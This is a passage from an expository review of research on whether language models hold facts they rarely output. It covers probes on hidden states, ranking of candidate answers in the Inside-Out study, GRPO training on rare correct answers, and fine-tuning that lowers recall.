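Researchers train the probe's weights on examples labelled correct or incorrect, then test the probe on new examples. The language model's parameters do not change.

If a probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain something that is correlated with correctness. That could be the fact itself, how plausible the answer sounds, or some regularity in how the researchers picked their examples. A probe that does badly is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the fact, because a different probe might succeed.

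Many studies evaluate probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct item higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The measure K from *Inside-Out* applies the same idea to the answers to a single question.

### The search for a truth signal

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth signal without using labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering it "Yes" and the other "No", and trained a probe to give them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that make this sum as small as possible:

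(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from giving both statements 50%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method may find something other than knowledge, because any property that holds for just one statement in each pair would satisfy the formula equally well.

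Later researchers mostly went back to using labels. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that a model may encode the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. Their probes did not transfer well between different kinds of tasks.

Gekhman and colleagues also noted that a probe that classifies answers one at a time might detect only that the model is unsure about an answer. A model can be unsure about "Columbia" without having stored "Larkfield".

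### A thousand answers to each question

*Inside-Out* tests whether a probe can rank the right answer above wrong answers to the same question. The study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each model. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a work's author. The candidate answers were the model's greedy answer, 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and the reference answer if it was not already among them.

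To train their probe, Gekhman and colleagues took 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding and paired each greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. A probe trained on an ordinary mix of the model's outputs could learn to recognise familiar questions, because most right answers in that mix belong to questions the model knows and most wrong answers to questions it doesn't. Recognising familiar questions would not help the probe choose between Larkfield and Columbia. The researchers also removed overlaps between the training and test facts and used the layer whose probe did best on a separate set of about 200 questions.

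They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output:

- the probability of the answer
- the same probability adjusted for length, by taking the *n*th root for an answer of *n* tokens
- a verification score, which is the probability that the model picks "correct" when it sees the question with the answer and has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect"

The probe had a higher average K than the best of the three output-based scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of that size, the probe would rank 70% of the pairs correctly if the best output-based score ranked 50% correctly, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge, measured this way, varies a lot between models of similar size.

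### Why verifying is easier than generating

The verification score was the best output-based score in every combination. Llama's gap was small mainly because its verification score was good. The probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger.

When a model generates an answer, "Larkfield" competes for probability with every other label and every other wording. When it verifies "Larkfield", it is given the whole name and scores how well it fits, separately from other candidates. A stored link too weak for the model to start the answer may be strong enough for it to recognise the answer, as in the multiple-choice tests by Calderon and colleagues.

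Like the verification score, the probe has the advantage of reading a finished answer, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing the probe with the probability of generating the answer. The 40% figure is already based on the fairer kind of comparison, because it uses the best output-based score each time.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found almost no gap between what models encode and what they answer when the models could see the options. They trained probes to pick the right option from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On five benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below the models' own to 3.4 points above it. The models could already answer most of these questions, with accuracies between 55% and 91%, so the results are weaker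 evidence about obscure facts than those in *Inside-Out*.

### The Volvo B58

The question about the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, shows how the four scores can differ. Gemma's greedy and sampled answers included only five different names. Adding the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", made six candidates, two of them correct.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | Verification | Probe |
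|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Verification moves "Volvo Buses" from last to joint first, but its tie with "BMW Group" doesn't count toward K. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones.

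The probe's scores are low, though. It gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect how low or close they are.

Gekhman and colleagues present the case as an example of knowledge that the model encodes but fails to express. It is a weak example, because a probe could rank the two Volvo answers first just by giving higher scores to answers that share a word with the question.

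### Right answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. A stricter count also requires that no right answer appeared in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%. This was true of 7.2% of the questions. The judge model's most common mistake was to accept a wrong answer. This mistake cannot inflate the stricter count, which includes only questions where the judge accepted none of the samples.

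These figures are more impressive if the reference answer had to outrank many wrong answers. A random ranking would put it first one time in five with four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, but only about one time in 100 with 100. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how often a random ranking would have put it first. The 9% and 7.2% also compare the probe with sampling, not verification. Some of these answers might have ranked first under the verification score too, in which case the model's output would have been enough to identify them.

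The researchers also used the probe to choose one answer per question. The figures are averages over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable candidate | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the model's own answers | 44.3% |

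This table is more relevant than the 9% figure to a right answer that appears once in 128 attempts. For 23.1% of the questions, greedy decoding gave a wrong answer although a right one was among the samples. Using the probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a net recovery of about one in nine of these right answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may be lucky guesses. A better probe might recover more, but this result gives little support to the idea that most of the right answers a model rarely produces are stored facts.

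Adding the reference answer raised accuracy by another 8.3 points. Those gains came from the 64% of questions where the model had not produced that answer, so the probe picked out roughly one in eight of the added answers. The rate was similar for answers the model sometimes gives, though one would expect the model to know those better. The comparison is rough because the 2.5-point gain over greedy decoding is net of questions that greedy decoding got right and the probe got wrong. Still, the similarity is a reason to check whether something other than correctness makes the added answers stand out.

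### Clues in the wording

A probe can find right answers simply because the wrong ones look different. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that chose one of four answers to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers among the four, it chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose a right one 35 times. Most of the sets of four included an answer too malformed to mark, and avoiding that answer was often enough to get a right one. On 32 questions where every answer was usable, the probe chose a right one 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

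Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same problem when they asked small models to write logical conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, covering its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models' wrong conclusions were often fragments, which a reader could recognize from the text alone.

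This objection applies to *Inside-Out*, because comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove differences in their form, though it should matter less for short names than for whole conclusions. In the probe's training data, the right answers all matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce stranger text. The probe could therefore have learned to score names in their standard form higher, and the reference answers that the researchers added by hand always have that form. This would help the probe rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW engines", but not above "BMW", which is also in standard form. One could measure the effect by adding the reference answer from a different question of the same kind to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks it first. Gekhman and colleagues report no such test.

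The model probably assigned higher probabilities to the right training answers than to the wrong ones, so the probe could have learned to recognise probable answers. It can't have relied on probability alone, because some of the answers it ranked first had almost no probability. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a useful control, a probe trained only on wrong answers, one with a high probability and one with a low probability for each question. If such a probe can still pick out right answers, it is probably detecting probability and not truth.

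A probe can also learn a rule from its labels. In Park and colleagues' social bias test, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time and were more accurate. The hidden states may have contained the right answers, but the probes could also have learned from their labelled examples that "undetermined" is often right.

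### Errors that models really make

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true and false statements, some as easy as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got an average accuracy of 83% from a middle layer. When they tested the same kind of probe on false statements that were plausible to the model, accuracy fell to 74%.

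They then tested probes on the models' own answers to trivia questions, using only questions that a model got right about half the time. The probes' average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer, for Llama 2 7B and another model of similar size, where chance would give 50%. This is a serious problem for claims based on artificial falsehoods, because a probe is most useful for detecting the mistakes a model actually makes.

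*Inside-Out* largely avoids the problem because all its wrong answers, in both training and testing, came from the model being tested. But its probe was given an easier test in one respect, since it was trained and tested on the same four kinds of question, whereas Servedio and colleagues tested their probes on questions from a quiz site that they had left out of training. The *Inside-Out* probe's success on questions about record labels therefore doesn't show that it would work on questions about, say, dates of birth.

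### Familiar questions

Some probes use only the question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. They can do this without detecting any stored fact, since questions about famous people are easier for every model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes predict a model's success better from its own hidden states than from another model's. For example, they trained probes to predict Llama's success from Gemma's hidden states as it read the same question.

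For two of three models tested on three sets of factual questions, a probe predicted a model's success about as well from another model's internal states as from the model's own. The models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own states were the better predictor in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the distance between the best rival's AUC and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if the signal comes from looking up a fact. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

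So hidden states contain a little model-specific information about factual recall. The main objection, that a probe may only be measuring how easy a question is, doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, which compares candidate answers to the same question. A probe that measured only how easy the question is would give Larkfield and Columbia the same score, so it couldn't rank one above the other.

### The model's own verdict

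A probe may also detect whether the model would endorse an answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) focuses on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Four models answered questions about maths and film actors, each question eight times. Lu took one right and one wrong answer per question, asked the model whether it believed each one, and kept the pairs where it was confident in both judgements.

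Lu computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, without using the model's verdicts, and used it as a probe. A probe for correctness should rank right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. In all eight tests, with the probe built on maths and tested on films or the reverse, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.87. When Lu separated the signals for endorsement and correctness, only the endorsement signal transferred reliably. This remained true when Lu fitted the signals to differences between two answers to the same question, so comparing answers within a question does not by itself prevent a probe from mistaking endorsement for correctness.

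However, the *Inside-Out* probe ranked answers better than the verification score in every combination, so it corrected more of that score's mistakes than it introduced. If it had only copied the model's verdict, it should have done about as well as the score. Lu's probes were also tested on a new subject and used simple averages, while the *Inside-Out* probe was trained on the kinds of question it was later tested on. Copying the verdict may explain part of the probe's output, but not its lead over the verification score.

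Villuri and colleagues raise a different doubt about that lead. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, while a probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. Much of that information was also in the model's output scores. "Yes" outscored "no" by a wider margin for the valid conclusions, and that margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

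The wording of the verification prompt could explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards "yes" can't, because it raises the verification scores of all the candidates and leaves their order much the same. When Villuri and colleagues made models reply with arbitrary letters instead of words, one arrangement almost perfectly reversed the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model, giving an AUC of 0.03. The verification prompt in *Inside-Out* also asked for a letter, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every output-based score, but the main comparison included only one prompt of this type. That prompt contained no solved examples, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs. A better prompt might close some of the 57% gap for Gemma.

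### The fact or a plausible answer

The probe may also be detecting which answers are plausible, which is harder to rule out. Villuri and colleagues measured this for their logic task by removing the premises, which makes it impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of what looked like a judgement of validity came from the conclusion alone. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, the probe's AUC fell to 0.592 without the premises but was still 0.915 with them.

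*Inside-Out* has no equivalent test. Its answers are hard to guess from nothing, but ranking a list of candidates is much easier. A Norwegian novelist is more likely to be married to someone with a Norwegian name, and a folk trio is more likely to record for a folk label. Sampling the wrong answers from the model helps because many of them will be plausible, but they may still be less plausible than the right one.

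A ranking also cannot show that the model has no information. In the final test of *Inside-Out*, some candidate has to come first even if the model has never encountered the subject, and sometimes it will be the right one. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object that the labels used to train such probes reflect what people know, which may not be what the model knows. *Inside-Out* handles that problem fairly well by training on questions the model answers correctly.

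A probe might rank Larkfield first both in model A, which has a trace of the trio's label, and in model B, which treats every obscure folk act alike. If researchers replaced the trio's name with that of another little-known folk act and kept the same candidates, Larkfield should drop in model A's ranking but not in model B's. Running this check on the 7.2% of questions would show how many of those top rankings depend on the subject. Confirming that those that do come from the training data would also require knowing what the data contained.

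## Studies that train a model on its own rare correct answers

A probe leaves the language model unchanged, but researchers can also train the model further and measure whether correct answers become more common. If the training supplies a fact, a correct answer afterwards is little evidence that the model already contained it. But if accuracy rises on questions whose answers the training never supplied, the information probably came from the model's existing parameters.

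Yang and colleagues ran this test on short factual answers. They conclude that many correct answers the model rarely produces are stored knowledge, and that training can make them its most probable answers.

### Rewarding one right answer in five

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model never sees the reference answer. It answers each training question five times at temperature 1, without reasoning first, and a judge model gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

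advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the five answers about the folk trio's label are Columbia three times, Decca once and Larkfield, the correct answer, once. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so Larkfield has an advantage of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.2 ÷ 0.4 = −0.5.

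| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

GRPO reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only correct one in its group. When all five answers are wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), another study that uses GRPO, therefore sets every advantage in such a group to zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

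If training adjusted the model's scores for the trio's five possible labels directly, this group would raise Larkfield's score by 2 units and lower Columbia's by 1.5 (three times 0.5) and Decca's by 0.5. Atlantic's and Verve's scores would stay the same because neither label appeared. Each unit is tiny in practice. Larkfield's score has to rise by 4.35 relative to Columbia's for the two labels to be equally likely, because e^4.35 is about 77.5, the ratio of 62% to 0.8%.

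But early successes make later ones more frequent. At a probability of 0.8%, Larkfield appears in about 4% of groups of five attempts. At 8%, it appears in 34%. Yang and colleagues went through the training questions eight times, which gave the model 40 attempts at each. If Larkfield's probability stayed at 0.8% throughout, it would have a 27% chance of appearing at least once.

### Lucky guesses earn the same reward

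The reward carries information about the answer. Model B, which gives Larkfield a 0.8% probability for every obscure folk act, would sometimes answer "Larkfield" for the trio by luck. The reward would then teach it a fact it had never stored, because the algorithm reinforces a lucky guess exactly as strongly as a faint memory. Rising accuracy on the training questions therefore can't show what a model knew beforehand.

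Reward can even teach a model things that are false. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models to reason before answering and rewarded only the final answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, between 27% and 46% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. When the final answer was right, the reward also reinforced any false statements in the reasoning before it.

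Atmakuru and Goyal turned the false statements into multiple-choice questions. After training had reinforced a false statement, the models chose it about 4 percentage points more often. The rate hardly changed for false statements about questions outside the training set. The effect was strongest for the hardest training questions, where right answers were rare. The increase is modest, but training can't have been uncovering knowledge, because the statements were false.

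Yang and colleagues tested their models on separate questions and removed any that asked for the same fact as a training question, to avoid counting newly taught facts. A text-similarity model found the closest training questions for each test question, and a language model judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches, and 511 of the 11,313 from TriviaQA.

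Two questions counted as the same only if they asked about the same relation for the same subject, so a question about the trio's label would stay in the test even if Larkfield had been the answer to several training questions about other acts. The filter keeps the individual tested facts out of the training, but a model could still learn which answers are common.

### Accuracy before and after training

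Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training on the same questions:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the reference answers.
- Preference training (DPO) shows it the reference answer paired with its own most frequent wrong answer, and trains it to favour the reference.
- Rejection sampling draws five answers from the current model, trains it on one of the right ones, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds.

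The table gives the percentage of test questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with greedy decoding. PopQA is a set of questions about well-known and little-known subjects.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | 62.4 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Preference training | 30.5 | 64.4 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
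| Rejection sampling | 36.7 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

The two other main models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also gained 13 to 14 points on Natural Questions. None of the three improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where their scores changed by −0.7 to +0.8 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to having too few right answers for the training to reward.

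They credit the success of reinforcement learning to training the model on answers from its current state and to learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. The PopQA results fit this explanation less well, because supervised fine-tuning has neither feature yet achieved between 73% and 96% of the reinforcement-learning gain there, depending on the model.

Majority voting, which returns the most frequent of 32 sampled answers, barely improved on greedy decoding, and 64 samples were no better. This is expected, because Columbia remains the most frequent answer about the trio's label however many samples are drawn. Training, unlike voting, can make a rare answer more likely than a common one.

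Larger models also improved. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. The 7B version reached 34.1% after training, almost the same as the untrained 72B version. The 7B model presumably stores fewer facts, so the untrained scores can't simply measure how many facts each model stores. Either the 7B model stored many facts that it failed to produce before training, or the score depends partly on something else, such as how well the answers suit the test.

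Part of the rise comes from the judge rejecting a smaller share of right answers after training. People re-marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it, and found that the judge had rejected 11 of the 56 right answers from before but only 5 of the 64 from after. Yang and colleagues suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to mark. The judge had accepted none of the 80 answers that people considered wrong, but 80 is too few to rule out the small error rates that matter when only one answer in 128 is marked right.

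If those rejection rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 38% to about 50%, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

### Which failures the training repaired

Before training, Yang and colleagues had also sampled 128 answers to each test question. They took the questions that a model got wrong under greedy decoding and checked how many it got right after training. They call this share the repair rate. These are the results for Natural Questions:

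| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

(A model can be right in most of its samples and still fail under greedy decoding, for instance if the right answer has several wordings and a wrong answer has only one.) The repair rate rose with the number of hits, so for a question with one hit in 128, like the one about Larkfield, it would lie somewhere between the rates in the top two rows.

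The top row is the most surprising, because these questions were not in the training set and the model was never rewarded for answering them. Yang and colleagues infer that some of the facts were stored but "deeply suppressed". They are right that a model may have stored a fact even if it gives no correct answer in 128 attempts. But as with the WeaklyKnown facts, guessable answers could produce the same pattern, so the rising repair rate doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers or guessed them.

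Repair rates also count only improvements. If training only reshuffled a model's guesses, it would still correct some wrong answers while making some right ones wrong. Reshuffling can't explain a net gain of 16 points over the whole test, but it could explain some of the 6–13% repair rates.

Results on physics and mathematics problems also suggest caution about cases where a model solves a problem after training that it never solved before. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the independent researcher Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from more reliably solving problems the original model could already solve.

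Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the net gain on any test set. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed a new ability in just 3.5% of them. The factual repairs may well be more robust, because 128 misses are much stronger evidence of inability than eight, but they need the same kind of repeat test.

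### Nearly equal after 256 attempts

Yang and colleagues next gave the models more attempts at each test question, before and after training. On Natural Questions, a trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the original model with 16 or 32. The trained models still did clearly better with up to 64 attempts, but by 256 the pass@k scores before and after training were nearly equal. The same happened on TriviaQA and PopQA.

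They conclude that training mostly shifts probability towards answers that the original model could already produce. Their results are good evidence that training didn't add large numbers of new answers. They are weaker evidence that the answers were stored facts, since pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Two models can also reach similar totals at 256 attempts by succeeding on different questions, so the totals don't show that the original model could produce the particular answers that training made most likely.

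Reasoning had a different effect in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, where the gap between answering with reasoning and answering directly often widened with more attempts. Their models could generate new text about the subject before each answer, while Yang and colleagues' models had to answer immediately both before and after training.

### Training on one group of questions at a time

To find out which training questions matter most, Yang and colleagues sorted them by the number of right answers in 128 samples and trained a separate model on each group. They cut the groups to the same size and calculated how much of the full gain each one recovered:

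recovery = (accuracy after training on the group − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on all questions − original accuracy)

The figures are averages over three models and two question sets.

| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1–2 | left out |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no hits made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone recovered about 83% of the full gain. The paper's summary describes them as driving that percentage of the gain, which could be misread as a share of a total. The recovery rates from the three separate training runs, about 83%, 70% and 31%, add up to 184% because the improvements largely overlap. For Llama on Natural Questions, where the full gain was 16.2 points, these rates would mean gains of about 13.5, 11.4 and 5.0 points. Training on the 0 and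 3–64 groups together recovered the whole gain on average.

Yang and colleagues left out questions with one or two hits because so few are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. The experiment therefore has no separate result for questions that a model gets right about once in 128 attempts. Some questions with that success rate must still be in the group with no hits, since 36% of 128-sample runs would miss an answer as rare as Larkfield.

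A model could learn from questions it never got right before training, because it may occasionally guess the answer during training. Over eight rounds, 1,000 such questions produce 8,000 groups of five answers. If the average chance of a right answer is 0.2%, about 80 of those groups will contain one. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily in all three models. The models could have become better at producing facts they already stored, but they could also have been learning the answers from their rewarded guesses.

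The test results are more informative than the rising rewards, because the test asked for other facts. Rewarding "Larkfield" for the trio gives a model no information about who recorded a different act, so to improve the test score, training must have changed how the model answers questions in general. Training on only the questions that the model already got right at least half the time recovered 31% of the gain, so some of that change doesn't require rare successes.

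### How many successes training needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies how a few rewarded successes can change a model's general behaviour. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles. For example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. The best strategy is to try the key a couple of times and then switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how rare switching was in the original training data.

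They then used reinforcement learning and estimated how many groups of attempts would include a successful switch. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with about 80. When switching was too rare, training made it even rarer, because the model kept earning rewards for using the key.

In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool or for none. In one case, the model never tried the new tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The models had learned a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. The threshold of 35 applies only to this small artificial world, but the experiment shows that rare successes can improve performance on cases that training never rewarded.

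Facts differ from this rule because a model can work out what to do with a new chest from its experience with other obstacles, but it can't work out one trio's label from another's. Even if rewards teach a model a better general way of answering, it still needs either information about each new subject or a good guess. This is the strongest argument that Yang and colleagues' gains draw on stored knowledge, but it is weakened because training can also improve guesses.

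In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach models the contents of new documents, so the facts were new to the models. The sampled answers were often all wrong, which left reinforcement learning with nothing to reward, so they added the reference answer to each group of sampled answers. Yang and colleagues did not add reference answers, so their method depends on the model producing some right answers itself.

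Yang and colleagues also found smaller gains when they rewarded only answers that matched the reference wording exactly. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 1.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 13 to 16 points with the judge. They attribute the difference to a shortage of rewards, since many correct answers used different words and received none.

### Rewarding answers that follow reasoning

Yang and colleagues excluded reasoning to study direct recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) instead trained a model to use reasoning to recall facts. They suspected that models trained to reason about mathematics had not learned to search their own memory well. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of four reasoning models on factual questions by 0.8 percentage points on average, but three of the four did worse on mathematics.

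They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions, with eight attempts at each question. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and half a point if it contained the reference along with other text. The reasoning earned no points directly.

They scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the final answer to be the same as the reference. For the looser score, a second model extracts a single answer from the output, and that answer only has to contain the reference.

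| Test set | Exact match, before → after | Looser score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

The exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, but the looser score rose by only 10. Much of the 27-point gain therefore comes from the model writing answers in a form that the exact-match test accepts. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of reasoning models, where an automatic grader may record a gain because the trained model writes the same answer in a different place.

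The looser scores still show some real improvement. Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, so the gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are the most useful evidence, though many HotpotQA questions need more than one fact. The gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is harder to say what the model learned. Ma and Hewitt expected it to recall related ideas on the way to an answer, as a person might think of Australia's major cities before remembering Canberra. Its reasoning became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but in many cases where training had corrected an answer, the model just named the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Training on the original model's successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised the looser TriviaQA score by 3.7 points, compared with 9.9 points with reinforcement learning. So updating the model as it generated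 new attempts helped, even though its reasoning didn't look much better.

### A partial outside test

Ying and colleagues came closest to an outside test of Yang and colleagues' method when they used it as a baseline for their own. They trained on HotpotQA and tested on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed on any of the three (−0.2 to +0.4 points), and Qwen3 8B gained 0.7 to 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues had reported clear gains when they trained on one of these sets and tested on another.

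Ying and colleagues included retrieved facts in their prompts and went through the training data once instead of eight times, so this isn't a proper replication. Their results also varied with the model. A more standard version of GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's TriviaQA accuracy from 50.9% to 61.4%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's only from 51.6% to 51.8%. At the least, rewarding a model for right answers doesn't automatically produce the gains.

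### Fine-tuning that lowers recall

Training can also make a model worse at producing facts it still holds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its medical accuracy rose slightly, but its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%.

To check, they tested the same facts in several ways. On a sample of TriviaQA questions, exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the right answer also remained the model's top choice about as often as before. So for most of these questions, the right answer had not become a low-probability output.

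The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly afterwards, as scored by exact match. In 77.3% of them, the later answer was too long or in the wrong format. The medical training had paired each answer with an explanation, and in one example the model began its trivia answer correctly but then continued into an explanation. Some of the other answers were factually wrong. When the prompt included four solved examples, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly without any further training.

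Chen and colleagues also prevented some of the loss. During the medical training, they kept the model's next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text close to those of the original model. This raised the TriviaQA score from 44.0% to 51.6%, although they had filtered out text that mentioned the test answers. Ordinary training on the same Wikipedia text lowered the score to 32.9%, so the improvement did not come from exposure to the text.

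The study makes a convincing case that a model can retain most of the facts even when its measured recall drops sharply. The case is convincing because the model had answered all 300 questions correctly before the medical training. But someone who gets "Larkfield" from a model once in 128 attempts has no earlier success to compare it with.

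## Studies in which what the model learned is known

In most of the studies so far, researchers infer from a model's answers or hidden states that it has stored a fact, then use that inference to explain why the same model failed to produce the fact. If the inference is wrong, nothing else in the study would expose the mistake. Other researchers choose which facts to train a model on, or search its training data. They at least know that a fact was in the training data, though the model may not have stored it.

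### A hundred thousand invented people

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used 100,000 made-up people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, chosen mostly at random, and a six-sentence biography containing all six. The random choices make it easy to calculate how often a model would guess a detail correctly by chance. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model that had learned nothing about a person would have about a 0.2% chance of giving the right date at least once in 128 attempts.

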